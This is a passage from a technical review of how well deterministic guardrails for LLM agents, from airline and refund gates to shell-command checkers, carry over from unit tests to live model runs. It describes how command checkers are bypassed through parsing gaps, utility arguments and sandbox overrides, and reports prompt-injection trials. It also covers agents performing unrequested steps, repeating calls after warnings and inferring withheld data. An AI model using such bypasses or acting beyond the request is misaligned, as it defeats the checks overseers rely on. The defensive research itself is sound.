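The notes in the refund tests are two words long. Arguments in real use can be far longer, but published figures mostly count everything the model writes in a step, including reasoning and messages to the user, so they give a rough upper limit on argument length. In Zhu and colleagues' data, the median was 252 tokens for Claude and 184 for Codex. One step in 100 exceeded 6,571 tokens (several thousand words) for Claude and 3,508 for Codex. A guard that cuts off long input, or slows down on it, could pass every test with short arguments and still fail on long ones.

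A compound command joins several commands in one string, so a single call can change directory, run the tests and delete a temporary file. The guard must then make one decision about several actions. Badertdinov and Golubev's program allows for this by recording an ordered list of operations for each call. Baumann and colleagues assign each shell call to one category, so their breakdown doesn't show how many commands a call contained. But the command for changing directory comes first in their list of file commands, and many of those calls probably contained other commands too, because changing directory achieves little by itself. AgentLogs includes the text of the commands, so anyone can count the compound ones.

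An agent can also issue several calls at once, so two simultaneous 60-dollar refunds could get past a guard that adds up earlier refunds. In Liu and colleagues' Copilot data, 93% of batches contained one call. Most of the others had two or three, but the largest had 108. Reads often ran in parallel, while edits and commands rarely did. This is reassuring for coding agents, but may not hold for agents that handle refunds.

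Retries are much more common. About 9.1% of Copilot's turns (a turn is one user request and everything the agent does in response) contained long loops of failures and new attempts, with a median of 34 batches of tool calls. The average over all turns was about eight calls. If 34 is also close to the mean for the failing turns, they produce

0.091 × 34 ≈ 3.1

of those eight calls, or more than a third of the total. Not all of these calls are retries, and the failures that Liu and colleagues describe are things like broken builds and missing dependencies, not refusals by a guardrail. But a large part of what reaches a coding agent's guardrail comes from a model that is already trying to recover from something.

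### The missing numbers

To protect users, Liu and colleagues did not collect tool arguments, prompts or file contents for the largest dataset. They report that the success rate of some Copilot tools falls to roughly 73%, but outsiders cannot tell how many failures came from malformed arguments and how many from valid commands that didn't work. Zhu and colleagues removed the text of the arguments before releasing their data and kept only the number of characters.

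The public collections that do include arguments are less representative. AgentLogs covers only public repositories with at least ten stars, and GitHub's Copilot agent carried out 98.8% of the recorded runs. In SWE-chat, about 69% of the data comes from Claude Code, and about 16% of the sessions come from the repository of the company that makes the logging tool.

None of these collections covers customer support or payments, so they cannot show how often a real support agent sends an amount as text, leaves out an order number or makes one up. The companies that run such agents could count these cases in their own logs.

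## How did guardrails that passed their own tests do when a model made the calls?

Researchers mostly use simulations to study booking and refund guardrails because there are no public logs from real support agents. Several teams have tested a guardrail both by itself and with live models, which allows at least a rough comparison of the results.

### A simulated service desk

Much of this work uses τ²-bench, a benchmark in which one language model plays a customer and another, the agent under test, handles the request. The agent has a company policy in its prompt and tools that read and change a mock database. The benchmark has 50 tasks for an airline, 114 for a shop and 114 for a phone company. In one airline task, the customer asks to cancel a reservation that doesn't qualify, and the agent should refuse. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state and the agent has given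 the customer the required information. Because models behave differently from run to run, researchers often repeat each task and count how many tasks the agent completes on every attempt.

The airline tasks suit guardrail research because the booking tools do not enforce the cancellation rules, and the policy document includes a warning to the agent about this. In 24 of the 50 tasks, the agent should refuse and change nothing, so a false allow can let through a change that should not happen. The other 26 require a change to the database, which a false block can prevent. Each task also has a reference solution listing the changes a correct agent would make, so researchers can check results against answers that the guardrail's programmer did not write.

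In *POLICYGUARD*, Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026) counted 43 requirements in the airline policy. A guard can check 14 of them, such as the limit of five passengers per reservation, from a call's arguments alone. The other 29 depend on the conversation or on an earlier lookup. For example, the customer must explicitly agree before the agent changes a booking, and the booking call doesn't show whether that happened.

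### Sixteen rules for an airline

Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, put a deterministic gate in front of the airline's six tools that write to the database. A language model read the policy and wrote 16 rules, each describing calls to refuse. The gate checks every write against these rules and the current database. If it refuses a call, the agent gets the reason as an ordinary tool error.

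The rules gave the expected decision in 32 of 33 hand-written tests. The one failure was a false allow. The policy forbids customers from paying for a flight change with a travel certificate, but no rule blocked it.

However, the expected decisions in those tests already reflected a correction. Zhang and colleagues had compared their rules with the benchmark's reference solutions and changed two rules. One had refused to cancel a reservation if any of its flights had already departed, but some reference solutions cancelled such reservations. The other had treated a swap between two airports in the same city as a change of destination. A hand-written version of the rules from before this audit scores 31 out of 33, failing only these two cases. If the tests had been based on the same early reading of the policy, both original rules would have passed.

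The audit may not have made both rules more accurate. It removed the rule that the agent must not cancel a reservation once one of its flights has departed, but Kang and colleagues include that rule in their list of requirements. Removing it may have made the gate agree with the benchmark's answers but not with its policy.

Zhang and colleagues also had the model write new rules from the same document, using the earlier reading. The table compares the versions on the hand-written tests and on the writes in the reference solutions, which a correct gate should allow. There are two sets of reference writes because the benchmark's tasks changed over time. In the middle row, the test score is for the hand-written rules, and the other two figures are for the model's rules under the same reading.

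| Rules | Hand-written tests passed | Reference writes blocked, older tasks | Reference writes blocked, newer tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the audit (used live) | 32 of 33 | 1 of 55 | 0 of 49 |
| Before the audit | 31 of 33 | 4 of 55 | 0 of 49 |
| Fresh set, before the audit | 28 of 33 | 14 of 55 | 10 of 49 |

The fresh set would have blocked a fifth of the correct writes in the newer tasks, mainly because its rules for basic economy tickets were too strict. Only two of its five test failures involved those rules, so the tests revealed the main problem but gave little indication of its size. Asking the model for the rules a second time made more difference than the audit did.

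### The airline gate with live agents

In the live trial, Zhang and colleagues ran each airline task twice with the gate and twice without it, using Qwen3-235B as both agent and customer. Without the gate, 54 of the 100 runs included a wrongful write, meaning one absent from the task's reference solution. The gate blocked 33 calls in 24 runs, most often cancellations that did not qualify (14) or compensation of the wrong amount (8). With the gate, runs with a wrongful write fell to 35, and task success rose from 39% to 54%. The 95% confidence interval for that gain is 4 to 26 percentage points.

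The gate rarely blocked permitted writes in live calls, as expected from the hand-written tests. It refused only one live call that matched a reference solution, and the policy required that refusal because the agent had tried to change the flights on a basic economy ticket before upgrading the ticket.

With the gate, none of the writes that went through broke any of the 16 rules, compared with 26 without it. This is little evidence that the rules are right, since Zhang and colleagues used the same rules to count the violations. There were still 35 runs that contained a wrongful write. In 21 of them, the agent called the right tool with the wrong arguments, such as the wrong flight or passenger details. If the customer is eligible for either flight, the gate can't detect that the agent chose the wrong one.

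The test score also did not predict how much the gate would help. With the smaller Qwen3.6-35B as the agent, the same rules raised task success only from 73.0% to 75.5%, which could easily be chance. Without the gate, this model broke one of the rules in 7 of 200 runs, compared with 24 of 100 for the larger model. To predict the benefit, a developer would need to know how often the agent attempts forbidden calls, which a test of the guardrail alone cannot measure.

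Zhang and colleagues also tried a softer gate that returned a warning for a forbidden call but let an identical second call through. The agent repeated nine of the 30 calls that drew a warning, and eight of those nine went through and violated the policy, usually because the simulated customer kept insisting. The gate would have passed a unit test, because its code worked as intended.

In another of their experiments, which simulated purchasing projects, the gate allowed a step only if all the steps it depended on were complete. When the user asked for a step too early, Qwen3.6-35B sometimes carried out the missing steps without being asked and then the one the user wanted. Every call satisfied the rule when the gate checked it, because the rule didn't take the user's request into account. Over 50 runs, 15 premature and 21 unrequested steps got through this way. Both numbers fell to zero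 when the gate also refused any step that the user had not just asked for.

### Guards that block too much

*Towards Enforcing Company Policy Adherence in Agentic Workflows* (Zwerdling, Boaz and colleagues, 2025) automated the testing too. In its system, ToolGuard, a language model works out which parts of a policy apply to each tool and writes examples of requests that comply with or break them. The system turns these examples into tests. A model then writes a Python guard for each tool and keeps repairing it until the guard passes all the tests or the model runs out of attempts.

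Zwerdling and colleagues judged the guards on 61 tests separate from the generated ones. One of them wrote these by hand for the airline's six tools that write data, and another reviewed them. The best guards, from GPT-4.1, passed 82% of these tests on average when people had matched the policy to the tools, and 75% when a model had done the matching. Some guards may have run out of repair attempts before passing all the generated tests, but repairing code against one suite did not make it pass all of another suite for the same policy.

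Errors in both the code and the reading of the policy contributed to the failures. Zwerdling and colleagues found invented code that stopped some guards from finishing, so those guards failed tests in which the call was permitted. In the matching step, the best model found only 77% of the relevant policy passages.

Zwerdling and colleagues tested guards in live runs on 22 tasks where the customer asks for something the policy forbids, taken from τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench. With the fully automatic guards, average success rose from 45.0% to 68.5%, and the share of tasks completed in all ten attempts from 22.7% to 50.0%. An overly strict guard would lose little on such tasks, so these results don't show whether the guards would also block legitimate requests.

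Kang and colleagues later ran ToolGuard on all 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, using new guard code generated by GPT 5.4. The table shows how many tasks each agent completed in all four trials, without the guard and with it.

| Agent | Tasks that call for a refusal (24) | Tasks that need a change (26) | All tasks (50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 18 → 21 | 5 → 5 | 23 → 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23 → 24 | 13 → 5 | 36 → 29 |
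| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 18 → 19 | 6 → 3 | 24 → 22 |

ToolGuard helped all three agents refuse forbidden requests, but it also made Claude Sonnet 4.6 fail eight of the 13 tasks requiring a change that it had completed without the guards. Every agent's average single-trial success rate fell, by 6.5 to 23 percentage points. The guards blocked 71% to 79% of attempted writes. Some of the blocked writes did break the policy, since an agent can make a forbidden call during a legitimate task, but the fall in task success shows that many of the blocks did harm.

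Kang and colleagues compared ToolGuard with their own system and do not report how their copy of the guards scored on the 61 hand-written tests, so test scores and live results can't be compared as closely here as for the airline gate. The live results do show how much the choice of tasks matters. ToolGuard looked like a clear improvement on the 22 forbidden requests, but it made two of three agents worse overall on a fuller set.

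### When the guard cannot see the conversation

Kang and colleagues attribute much of the trouble to missing information. They state that ToolGuard's guards receive no conversation history, but Zwerdling and colleagues describe guards that have access to it. The two papers may describe different versions of the code.

Some errors are unavoidable if the guard can't see the conversation. For example, an agent might make the same booking call twice, once after the customer has confirmed and once without asking. The policy permits only the first. A guard that receives only the call must give both the same answer, so it will get one of them wrong.

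Kang and colleagues prove a general version of this. Let A be the call, H the history before it, and p(H, A) the probability that the policy permits the call given both. A guard that has only A can do no better than to estimate the average of p over all the histories that lead to that call. Its mean squared error is then higher than that of the best guard with full information by

E[Var(p(H, A) | A)]

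This is how much the right answer varies, on average, between histories that end in the same call. If half of the booking calls of a certain form follow a confirmation, p is 1 for half of them and 0 for the rest, so the variance is 0.25. A guard that must answer yes or no will be wrong on half of these calls either way.

A unit test can easily hide this problem. If the tester writes down only a booking call and the expected decision "allow", the guard can pass without receiving the part of the state that makes the decision correct.

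Kang and colleagues' own system, PolicyGuard, uses a language model to check each write against the policy and the conversation, so it is not a deterministic guardrail. When they tested a version without the conversation, none of the 104 runs of tasks that needed a change succeeded, compared with 26% when the checker had the conversation. A deterministic guard could get some of the same information from structured records, for example if the application stored each confirmation with the exact booking it applied to.

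### A proxy tested with properties and deliberate errors

The guardrails described so far decide whether a call may run. Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, built one that also controls what the call returns. It is a proxy, a program between the agent and the systems the agent uses. It can refuse a call, narrow a query before it runs, and remove protected records or fields from the result before the model reads them.

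The proxy had to pass a set of tests before any live trial. Some compared complete requests and responses with hand-written expectations. Others checked general properties, for example that the order of the rules never affects the outcome and that adding a restriction never lets an agent do more. Millstone and colleagues also used mutation testing, deliberately adding errors to the code that combines the rules, and the tests caught all 23 errors that changed its behaviour.

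They then gave four models (Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini) 71 tasks on mock versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two products that companies use to track work. They counted a run as a failure if protected data reached the model, an exact protected value appeared in its answer, or a forbidden change went through. When the agents had only rules in their prompts, 57.6% of runs failed. Adding the proxy reduced this to 0.2%. Some scenarios had many more tasks than others, and when each scenario is weighted equally, the reduction is 41.2 percentage points.

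In these proxy runs, no protected data reached a model and no forbidden change went through. The tests had covered both protections, and their results predicted the live results very well here. The three problems that did appear involved things the tests hadn't covered.

The most common fault was in the mock systems behind the proxy. To narrow a query, the proxy adds the policy's conditions to the agent's own. In 116 of 852 runs, the mock system could not handle the combination and fell back on a less exact search, which in 65 cases was broader than the policy intended. The proxy's own logic was correct, and the fault appeared once real agents wrote their part of the query. Leaving out all 116 runs changes the reduction only slightly, to 40.5 points, but a similar fault in a product could expose data if no later filter caught it.

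The other two problems involved inference. In four of the 1,065 runs with the full proxy, the final answer contained a protected value that the proxy had withheld but the agent had worked out from information it was allowed to have. In another run, an agent learned about a hidden field from the number of records that matched its searches. The policy removed particular values from particular responses, which Millstone and colleagues say does not stop someone from deducing them. Neither the code nor the form of the inputs was at fault.

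The share of runs in which the agent did what the user asked fell from 79.1% to 60.9%. Part of that drop was intended, because in 12 of the 71 tasks the proxy was supposed to refuse the call or hold it for approval. Only five tasks involved a call that should pass through unchanged, so the study provides little evidence about how often the proxy would interfere with ordinary work.

### What a proof leaves to the live trial

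A formal proof offers more than any set of tests because it covers every input that meets its assumptions. *LEANGUARD* proves that its monitor allows only calls that satisfy a formal policy, which has 45 rules for the three τ²-bench businesses. Without the monitor, five Qwen models carried out at least 33 calls that the rules forbid, in 28 of 1,390 runs, but they carried out none with it.

That zero follows from the design, much as it did for the airline gate. The language model judge described earlier provides a more independent measure, though it is sometimes wrong. It flagged 9.7% of runs without the monitor and 6.5% with the version that explains its refusals. Apparent violations of the written policy therefore fell by only about a third, even though the monitor guaranteed no violations of the formal policy.

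The live trial also revealed false blocks, which the proof does not rule out. Task success fell from 72.7% to 68.9% when refusals came without a reason. When refusals included a reason, it fell only to 70.9%, a drop small enough to be chance. Nearly all of the loss was in the shop's tasks, where success fell by about eight points with or without reasons. One likely cause is a misreading of the policy in one of the two over-strict rules mentioned earlier. That rule lets an agent modify each order only once, and it applied to 158 of the calls that the monitor stopped.

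A fault in how the adapter handled the precision of prices stopped another 72 calls. The adapter is the code that turns a tool call and the database into facts the rules can use. The proof assumes those facts are correct, so a faulty adapter can cause wrong decisions even when the proof holds. As with the refund amounts that arrived as text, the rule was sound, but the code around it could not handle the form of the input. LEANGUARD blocks a call when an error occurs, so none of these calls went through unchecked.

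A single refusal can also make later calls fail. The LEANGUARD team ran a second benchmark, DTap, which includes both attacks and ordinary tasks. The monitor cut the success rate of direct attacks from 57.9% to 5.9%, but success on ordinary tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, largely because the team had given the agents no permission to make changes. In the medical tasks, the monitor refused to let agents register the patient, so most of their later calls failed because the patient did not exist. These cases made up half of the 1,918 ordinary runs that succeeded without the monitor and failed with it. A unit test of the registration rule would count the refusal as one right or wrong decision and would not show how much later work depended on it.

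### A proved function with a model in front of it

Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues (2025), in *VeriGuard*, combined generated tests with formal proof. A language model writes a policy function in Python together with conditions that the function must meet. The system repairs the function until it passes generated unit tests, and then a verification program called Nagini tries to prove a statement of the form

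{C_pre} p {C_post}

This means that if the inputs to the function p satisfy the condition C_pre, its result will satisfy C_post. As with LEANGUARD, someone still has to check that the conditions express what the user wanted.

VeriGuard has another gap that LEANGUARD avoids. A language model reads the text that passes through the agent and fills in the policy function's arguments, so the function does not read the tool call directly. The proof covers only the function, so it guarantees a correct decision about the arguments the model supplies, but those arguments may misdescribe the action. Since a model takes part in every decision, VeriGuard as a whole is not a deterministic guardrail.

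An example in VeriGuard's instructions to its policy-writing model shows how this could go wrong. The input text is a request to email two people, one identified by an email address and the other only by name. The sample output lists an address for both, so the second is a guess. Suppose the policy forbids email to anyone outside the company, and the guess is a company address but the person's real address is not. The proved function would correctly approve the guessed address, and the message could still go to an outsider. Hand-written tests of the function would also pass, because the tester supplies its arguments directly.

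On a benchmark of access to hospital records, VeriGuard made the right decision every time. On Mind2Web-SC, which has rules about what particular users may do on websites, it was right in 95.1% to 97.2% of cases, depending on the model. It caught at least 99% of the violations, but the rules permitted between 5% and 9% of the actions it blocked. Miculicich and colleagues do not separate errors in the policy function from errors in filling in its arguments, so these results don't measure how many errors the unproved step causes.

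Miculicich and colleagues' results on attacks don't show how much the formal proof contributes either. On a third benchmark, VeriGuard reduced the attack success rate to zero, but so did a plain language model that received the same information and judged each action directly. VeriGuard's advantage was that agents completed more of their legitimate tasks. When the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time, the attack success rate reached zero before they added the formal proof.

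## Do a command checker's test scores carry over to real coding agents?

VeriGuard's proved function checks a model's description of an action, and that description can be wrong. Guardrails for shell commands have a similar weakness even when no model is involved. Such a guardrail, usually called a checker, splits the command string into separate commands and compares each one with the developer's rules. If it allows the string, the agent passes the original text to the shell, which interprets it independently. If the shell interprets it differently, it runs something the checker did not approve.

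Developers know about this problem. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (Joshi, 2026) lists 30 decisions that the software around a model has to make. One is to approve a command only if the checker has read it exactly as the shell will, which Joshi's own product does not yet do. *ParseGap* (Li, 2026) counts 171 public security advisories from July 2025 to October 2026 about ways to bypass approval checks on shell commands, 113 of them in a single product.

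Li tested the checkers of eight coding agents and built a stricter one called ShellPlan. The study covers both invented commands and commands from recorded agent runs, so readers can compare test scores with real use fairly directly.

### Observed effects as an oracle

Li's method, a form of differential testing, does not rely on a programmer's expected decision. It runs each command to find out what the command does:

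1. The vendor's unmodified checker receives the command and returns a decision.
2. Whatever the decision, Bash (a widely used shell) runs the same command in an isolated container, which has no network connection and a fresh copy of a small project.
3. Monitors record which programs the command starts and any lasting changes to the project or to certain folders outside it. Li's system compares these effects with a reference policy.

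The main reference policy is read-only. It allows only listed programs, mostly tools for inspecting files, and forbids any lasting changes to files.

Li calls a command active if running it from the given starting state has at least one forbidden effect. A checker commits a violation only when it allows an active command, so

false-allow rate = active commands allowed / all active commands

The restriction matters because generated attacks often don't work. For example, a random change might garble an attack so that the shell only prints an error. A simple count would record a success if the checker refused that string and a failure if it allowed it. Both would be wrong, because there was no attack to stop. Of the 4,546 inputs in Li's six attack suites, 372 had no forbidden effect. Removing them left 4,174 active commands.

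This oracle removes one source of human error, since nobody has to guess what a command will do. A person still decides which effects to forbid, and the monitors miss some effects. For example, Li's study does not count commands that only read private files.

*What a Policy Gate Can and Cannot Know* (Jing, 2026) used a similar oracle for a different gate, comparing snapshots of decoy files before and after each command. In 3 of 117 runs, the oracle could not attribute a change to the command, which happens when a command creates a file and also gives it a second name. In a run without the gate, one command erased the experiment's log, including 47 earlier results. The log was in a folder that the oracle didn't cover, so it recorded the command as having no effect.

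Jing also found that testers need to check the test cases before interpreting a false-allow count. On 216 commands adapted from a Windows benchmark, the Linux gate seemed to make 30 false allows. In 11, the adapted command no longer contained the attack. In nine others, the adaptation had moved a protected file into the folder where the agent was allowed to write. Only the remaining ten could be real blind spots.

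### One checker, very different scores

The table shows the share of active commands that each checker allowed in three of Li's suites under the read-only policy. The first suite contains attacks built from templates, the second contains commands that a program generated by mutation, and the third contains commands that Li took from the manuals of common utilities. Most commands in the third suite use permitted inspection programs to write files or start other programs.

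| Checker | Templates (968) | Mutations (2,685) | Utility manuals (55) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roo Code | 45.9% | 28.0% | 74.5% |
| Qwen Code | 43.3% | 30.4% | 85.5% |
| Cline | 42.7% | 48.7% | 80.0% |
| OpenCode | 9.3% | 10.3% | 74.5% |
| Gemini CLI | 4.2% | 6.9% | 74.5% |
| Continue | 2.5% | 3.9% | 16.4% |
| Codex CLI | 2.1% | 3.6% | 70.9% |
| Mistral Vibe | 0.9% | 3.9% | 36.4% |

Codex CLI is one of the best checkers on the two large suites, with false-allow rates of 2.1% and 3.6%, but its rate on the utility cases is 70.9%. Roo Code's rate is 22 times as high as Codex's on the templates, but nearly the same on the utility cases. Continue's rates are close to Codex's on both large suites, but Codex's rate is four times as high as Continue's on the utility cases.

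Codex's design probably explains much of this. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex splits a string into separate commands only if the string is a simple chain of plain words. If the string uses more advanced shell features, Codex applies its rules to the whole script as one unit, without trying to interpret it. A rule that permits one inspection program will not normally match such a script, so syntax tricks rarely succeed. The utility cases don't need these tricks, because Codex can parse the command correctly and still allow it if it starts with a permitted program.

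A single score for all the suites depends on how they are weighted. Codex allowed about 190 of the 4,174 active commands, or less than 5%, but the average of its rates on the six suites is about 26%. The figures differ because the mutation suite supplies 64% of the cases and Codex did well on it. Neither figure estimates the error rate in real use, since Li chose how many cases of each kind to include.

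### Parsing, program behaviour and sandboxing

Li identifies three places where a checker's decision can fail to match what happens on the machine. The first is parsing, where the checker can divide text into words or commands differently from the shell. Two of the products use an open-source parser with this kind of fault. Their checkers missed a second command as a result, so even rules that explicitly banned it had no effect.

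A program's behaviour can also cause a violation even when the checker and the shell parse the command the same way. Some programs that normally only display information will write a file or start another program when given certain arguments. All eight checkers allowed some of the 55 utility cases, from 9 for Continue to 47 for Qwen Code. Mistral Vibe has special checks for 15 programs and still allowed 20 of the cases. Testing a checker's rules for these programs with only typical uses would not reveal the problem.

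The last of the three is the sandbox, meaning the limits the operating system places on what a command can access. When Li ran the 55 utility cases in Codex's read-only sandbox, none made a lasting change. But Codex runs a command outside the sandbox if the developer's rules allow it, and the rules in Li's test allowed 39 of the 55.

Whether this is a defect depends on the reference policy. Li counts it as one because the allow rules overrode the read-only mode that the developer in the test had also selected. However, OpenAI's documentation defines an "allow" rule as permission to run a command outside the sandbox without asking. *Running Codex safely at OpenAI* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the company's own use of such rules for common harmless commands. If that is the intended policy, the code is correct and the developer's rule is too broad. Developers can attach example commands to a rule,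 but these would not reveal the disagreement, because Codex only checks whether each example matches the rule.

Some violations had other causes. In one product, an early check correctly decided to ask a human, but a later step changed the decision to "allow". A unit test of the early check alone would pass, so it would miss this error.

### Harmless commands in tests and in recorded runs

ShellPlan avoids the second reading. It translates the command string into a structured plan, checks the plan against the policy, and runs it without a shell. It also lists the arguments it accepts for common programs. It supports only part of the shell's language and sends everything else to a human.

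ShellPlan allowed none of the 4,174 active commands under read-only policies. Li had already seen where other checkers failed, and an earlier ShellPlan prototype without the argument lists had allowed 32 of the 55 utility cases. The zero on that suite therefore mainly shows that adding the argument lists worked.

ShellPlan's false blocks are a better test of whether scores carry over. Li used the same frozen version of ShellPlan throughout and wrote down the procedure for the recorded runs before starting them. The recordings came from 48 runs on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems from GitHub, and 12 runs of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, on a similar benchmark. The table shows how many read-only commands each checker refused or sent to a human.

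| Source of the commands | ShellPlan | Codex CLI |
|---|---|---|
| Li's first test set | 0 of 160 (0%) | not reported |
| Li's second test set | 12 of 161 (7.5%) | 37 of 161 (23.0%) |
| Recorded SWE-bench runs | 113 of 456 (24.8%) | about 27% |
| Recorded OpenHands runs | 108 of 108 (100%) | not reported |

A developer with only the first test set would conclude that ShellPlan never blocks read-only work. On the second set, ShellPlan blocked a third as many harmless commands as Codex, but in the SWE-bench runs their rates were almost equal. The second set predicted Codex's rate fairly well but ShellPlan's badly, so a test set that is realistic enough for one guardrail may not be for another. Continue's rate rose even more than ShellPlan's, from 11.2% of the second set to 68% of all read-only steps in the recorded SWE-bench runs.

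ShellPlan's rate on Li's second set also depends on which commands are counted. It is 10.3% for all 184 original commands, but 7.5% without the 20 script fragments that could not run alone and the three commands that used options the Linux versions of the programs don't accept.

Two ordinary constructs caused 198 of the 221 blocks in the recorded runs. In 130 cases, the command changed the current directory, which ShellPlan does not support. In the other 68, it used a common program that prints a file with line numbers. The policy didn't list that program as permitted, so those blocks show a gap in the policy more than an error in the code.

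All 345 shell commands in the OpenHands runs began by changing to the project's directory, which explains why ShellPlan blocked every read-only step. If all 108 of those blocks count as directory changes, the two constructs account for 90 of the 113 blocks on SWE-bench. Supporting both would cut the block rate on SWE-bench to 23 of 456, or about 5%, as long as nothing else in the affected commands caused a block.

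These patterns are fairly common. Basic file and directory commands made up 12.3% of all tool calls in Baumann and colleagues' logs. Testing ShellPlan on even one of the OpenHands recordings would have revealed the problem.

The 108 results behind the 100% figure should not be treated as independent. Nebius' *OpenHands trajectories with Qwen3 Coder 480B* describes a public collection of 67,074 OpenHands runs on the same benchmark, all from one model and one version of the agent software. If Li's 12 runs came from this collection, they show only how that model behaves with that version of the software. ShellPlan in its current form would be almost useless with that agent, but could work much better with another.

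### What the unit tests missed

ShellPlan passed 879 unit tests on Linux, including exhaustive checks of some parts of the shell's syntax, yet it blocked every read-only OpenHands step. Both results are possible because the tests compared the code with its design, which did not suit the way OpenHands writes commands. Li had designed ShellPlan to send directory changes to a human, so a unit test of that behaviour would expect a block.

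The unit tests also missed a fault in the code. ShellPlan replaces the shell, so it has to produce the same output. Li ran it on 1,523 shell commands from NL2Bash, a public collection, and it accepted 434. One of these produced the wrong output because ShellPlan had not passed the input on to a nested command. Li had predicted no mismatches. The fault posed no security risk, but an agent could act on the wrong output.

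Jing's gate had a similar problem with harmless commands. It made the right decision on all 61 cases in a fixed table, but when Jing gave it the complete scripts that an experiment would run, it asked for approval on all eight harmless ones. The gate was reacting to comment lines and to template text around the commands, neither of which appeared in the table. Once Jing removed the surrounding text, the gate no longer blocked any of the harmless scripts.

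### Forbidden commands in recorded runs

Li also counted false allows in the recorded runs. Of the 348 commands ShellPlan allowed, five made Git, the version-control program, update one of its own index files, which a literal reading of the read-only policy forbids. None of the others broke the policy (the 95% upper bound on the false-allow rate is 1.09%). The rest of this comparison leaves out housekeeping changes like these Git updates.

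On the same recordings, Roo Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI each made four false allows, all for commands that edited an existing file. OpenCode made 64, mostly because it allowed a common way of writing a block of text to a new file.

Li reports these counts as a share of the commands that each checker allowed, whereas the suite scores are a share of the forbidden commands. The two measures can be brought closer together. Cline's checker allowed 624 forbidden commands in these runs, so the runs must contain at least 624 of them. The false-allow rates are therefore at most

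4 / 624 ≈ 0.6% for Roo Code, Gemini CLI and Codex CLI

64 / 624 ≈ 10.3% for OpenCode

On the template suite, Roo Code allowed 45.9% of forbidden commands and OpenCode allowed 9.3%. The ranking reversed in the recorded runs, where Roo Code's rate was at least 70 times lower than on the template suite and OpenCode did much worse than Roo Code.

The likely reason is that the forbidden commands in the recordings were ordinary programming work, such as editing files and running tests, which a read-only policy doesn't permit. Agents doing this work have no reason to write the unusual commands in the template suite. Because an attacker would have a reason to write them, Roo Code's low rate here is weak evidence of its safety in a hostile setting.

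### Live trials with known weaknesses

Li ran the eight unmodified products with two models, GPT-5.6 Luna and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, to see whether the failures also occur when a model writes the call. Where the developer had configured rules to restrict the agent, forbidden effects occurred in 32 of 33 trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and 24 of 33 with DeepSeek. Li also ran 56 control trials, with harmless commands that should run and forbidden ones that the product should stop. All came out as expected, so the products' protections were active.

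The trials show that the failures can happen in the complete product as well as in a checker tested alone. The rates do not measure how often an agent would break a policy in normal use, because Li chose commands that were already known to get past the checkers and asked the models directly to run them.

In six of the ten trials without a forbidden effect, DeepSeek refused to make any shell call. In two more, it put the requested command inside another one, and the product asked for approval. In the last two, a separate check on file edits stopped the command. The forbidden effect therefore occurred in 56 of the 58 trials in which the models wrote exactly the command Li had given them. Tests of a deterministic checker carry over very well for a particular string, but it is hard to know which strings a model will write.

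For two of the products, Li instead put the instructions in a project file for the agent to read. The intended forbidden effect occurred in all nine of these trials with GPT-5.6 Luna and in three of nine with DeepSeek.

A separate benchmark measured how false blocks affect harmless tasks. Ten models each attempted nine attack tasks and ten harmless ones, with no human available to approve anything. Without a guardrail, 62 of the 90 attack runs succeeded, and with ShellPlan none did. ShellPlan also reduced the number of completed harmless runs from 93 to 74 out of 100. Four of the ten harmless tasks were written to include requests for shell features that ShellPlan doesn't support, so the drop would probably be smaller in ordinary work.

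Most of the loss came from the four smaller models, which completed 33 of their 40 harmless tasks without ShellPlan and 18 with it. The six frontier models completed all 60 of theirs without ShellPlan and 56 with it. Agents still finished 36 of the 54 harmless runs in which ShellPlan blocked a command, mostly by rewriting the command. To predict how many tasks a guardrail will cause to fail, a developer needs to know both how often it blocks the model and how well the model recovers.

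## What can recorded agent runs show before deployment?

A developer can estimate how often a guardrail will block an agent by replaying the agent's earlier tool calls through it. Replay needs no live model, so it is easy to repeat after every change to the rules. However, it cannot show how the agent would respond to a blocked call.

### How replay works

For the refund guard, a replay has four steps:

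1. Run the support agent without the guard, in a test copy of the shop or under supervision. Save every tool call together with the state at that moment, such as the order records and the refunds already paid.
2. Pass each saved call and its state through the guard in the original order, and note the decision and the rule behind it.
3. Separate the runs in which the agent completed the customer's request within the policy from the runs in which it failed or broke the policy.
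4. In the successful runs, count how often each rule refused each tool, and divide by the number of calls to that tool.

When a guardrail refuses a recorded call from a successful run, the refusal may be a false block, and a rule that refuses most calls from successful runs is probably faulty. The outcome of the run serves as the test oracle, so nobody has to write down an expected decision for every call. This oracle is coarse, because a run can succeed despite including a forbidden call.

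If the saved state is complete, replaying the recorded calls shows the decisions the guard would have made. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) compared a deterministic checker's decisions on finished runs with its decisions in simulated live use. The decisions matched on all 2,975 calls.

### Rules that could never work

In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) used replay as a final check on rules that a language model had extracted from policy documents. Each rule names the tools it guards and a condition from a fixed list, such as "the user has confirmed". The rule blocks calls to those tools either while the condition holds or until it does. The finished guardrail is deterministic. All three researchers work for the company that built the system. The company has not released it, but they published every rule they enforced.

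Before any replay, NOMOS checks whether each candidate rule could work at all, mainly by comparing it with the tools' schemas. It repaired or rejected 29 of the 79 candidates for the airline in τ²-bench (37%) and 7 of the 53 for the shop (13%).

| Defect | Airline | Shop |
|---|---|---|
| The rule covers all tools and can't be narrowed | 11 | 2 |
| The condition reads an argument that the tool doesn't have | 8 | 1 |
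| No available tool could ever satisfy the condition | 5 | 0 |
| The rule demands confirmation for tools that only read data | 5 | 0 |
| The rule blocks the tools needed to satisfy it | 0 | 4 |

The four shop candidates in the last row came from a clause requiring the agent to authenticate the customer first. The model applied this requirement to every tool, including the two lookups that perform the authentication, so the agent could never have authenticated anyone. A hand-written test checking that an unauthenticated customer can't change an order would still have passed.

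After NOMOS merged duplicates and dropped unstable candidates, 10 airline rules and 5 shop rules remained. When Yu and colleagues tried a separate set of candidates with all the checks turned off, 8 of 14 airline rules and 3 of 5 shop rules could not function.

### A rule that was the wrong way round

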